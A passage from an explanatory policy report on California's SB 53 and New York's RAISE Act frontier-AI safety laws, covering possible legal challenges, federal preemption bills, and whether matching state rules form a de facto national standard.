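Challengers could argue that the acts burden trade between states too heavily. That argument is weaker because the acts are similar, and a company that faces nearly the same duties twice can't easily complain of conflicting rules. A 2023 Supreme Court decision also weakens it, because the Court upheld a California law that set conditions for selling pork from pigs raised in other states.

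A free speech argument may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against part of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly object to publishing its opinions about catastrophic risk. The states would reply that they mostly require factual information about what a company has tested and how it manages danger.

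Both acts have clauses that allow the remaining provisions to stay in force if a court strikes down one part. For example, a ruling against the published risk summaries wouldn't necessarily end confidential incident reporting.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could limit state laws much more than the task force could. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

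The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of leading labs, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

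The quoted phrase would probably cover most of both state laws, since they apply to companies that train frontier models. States could try to save some provisions by arguing that a ban on false statements targets dishonesty, or that whistleblower protection is employment law. California's suit against OpenAI might also survive, because the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws don't target AI development.

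*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft of a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. California and New York would lose their disclosure rules, but developers would face federal rules much closer to SB 1047. For people worried about catastrophic risk, this could be a good trade if the federal government used its powers.

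By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Neither preemption draft has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again.

The White House accord doesn't override state law either, because it is voluntary. A company that hires an auditor under the accord must still comply fully with both states' laws. The accord could affect those obligations indirectly if Congress turned its commitments into a federal law that replaced the state ones.

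### Do two matching laws make a national standard?

California and New York are setting "de facto safety rules" for American frontier companies, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, calls New York's alignment with California a remarkably fast example of the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of California's rules to spread to other states.

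Someone in Texas can read the framework that a company publishes for California, and the company has little reason to write a weaker one for Texans. But Texas doesn't automatically receive incident reports or internal-use summaries, and its attorney general can't sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws also let each company decide how safe its models must be.

The Illinois law is evidence both for and against a national standard. Companies can use the same definition of a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois, but they will need an auditor for Illinois.

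Cooley warns that DIGIT's rules may create further differences between New York's requirements and California's, even if New York passes no new law. For example, DIGIT could require developers to send it their frameworks, which would be an extra task but wouldn't conflict with SB 53. A company could still run one programme by meeting New York's requirements and sending California whatever SB 53 requires.

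Changing who is covered would have a larger effect. Suppose California lowered its compute threshold to 5×10^25 operations and New York kept 10^26. A model trained with 6×10^25 operations would need a transparency report only in California. A large company could manage this easily, but a startup whose best model fell between the two thresholds would become a frontier developer in California but not in New York.

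A federal definition could also cause the two states' definitions to diverge. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where this fits the act's purposes. New York's law has no equivalent instruction, so a federal change might lead to an amendment in California but not in New York.

The stronger rules both states are considering, such as mandatory safety standards in California and state-licensed examiners in New York, create the greatest risk that developers will have to do separate compliance work for each state. Newsom's September order also asked experts to consider independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

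Publishing one framework in two states costs almost nothing, but passing two different sets of safety tests could be expensive. If California required four weeks of testing by one method and New York six weeks by another, a company would have to wait for New York's tests to release a model in both states on the same day. The states could avoid this by accepting each other's test results, but neither current law lets one state's approval count in the other.
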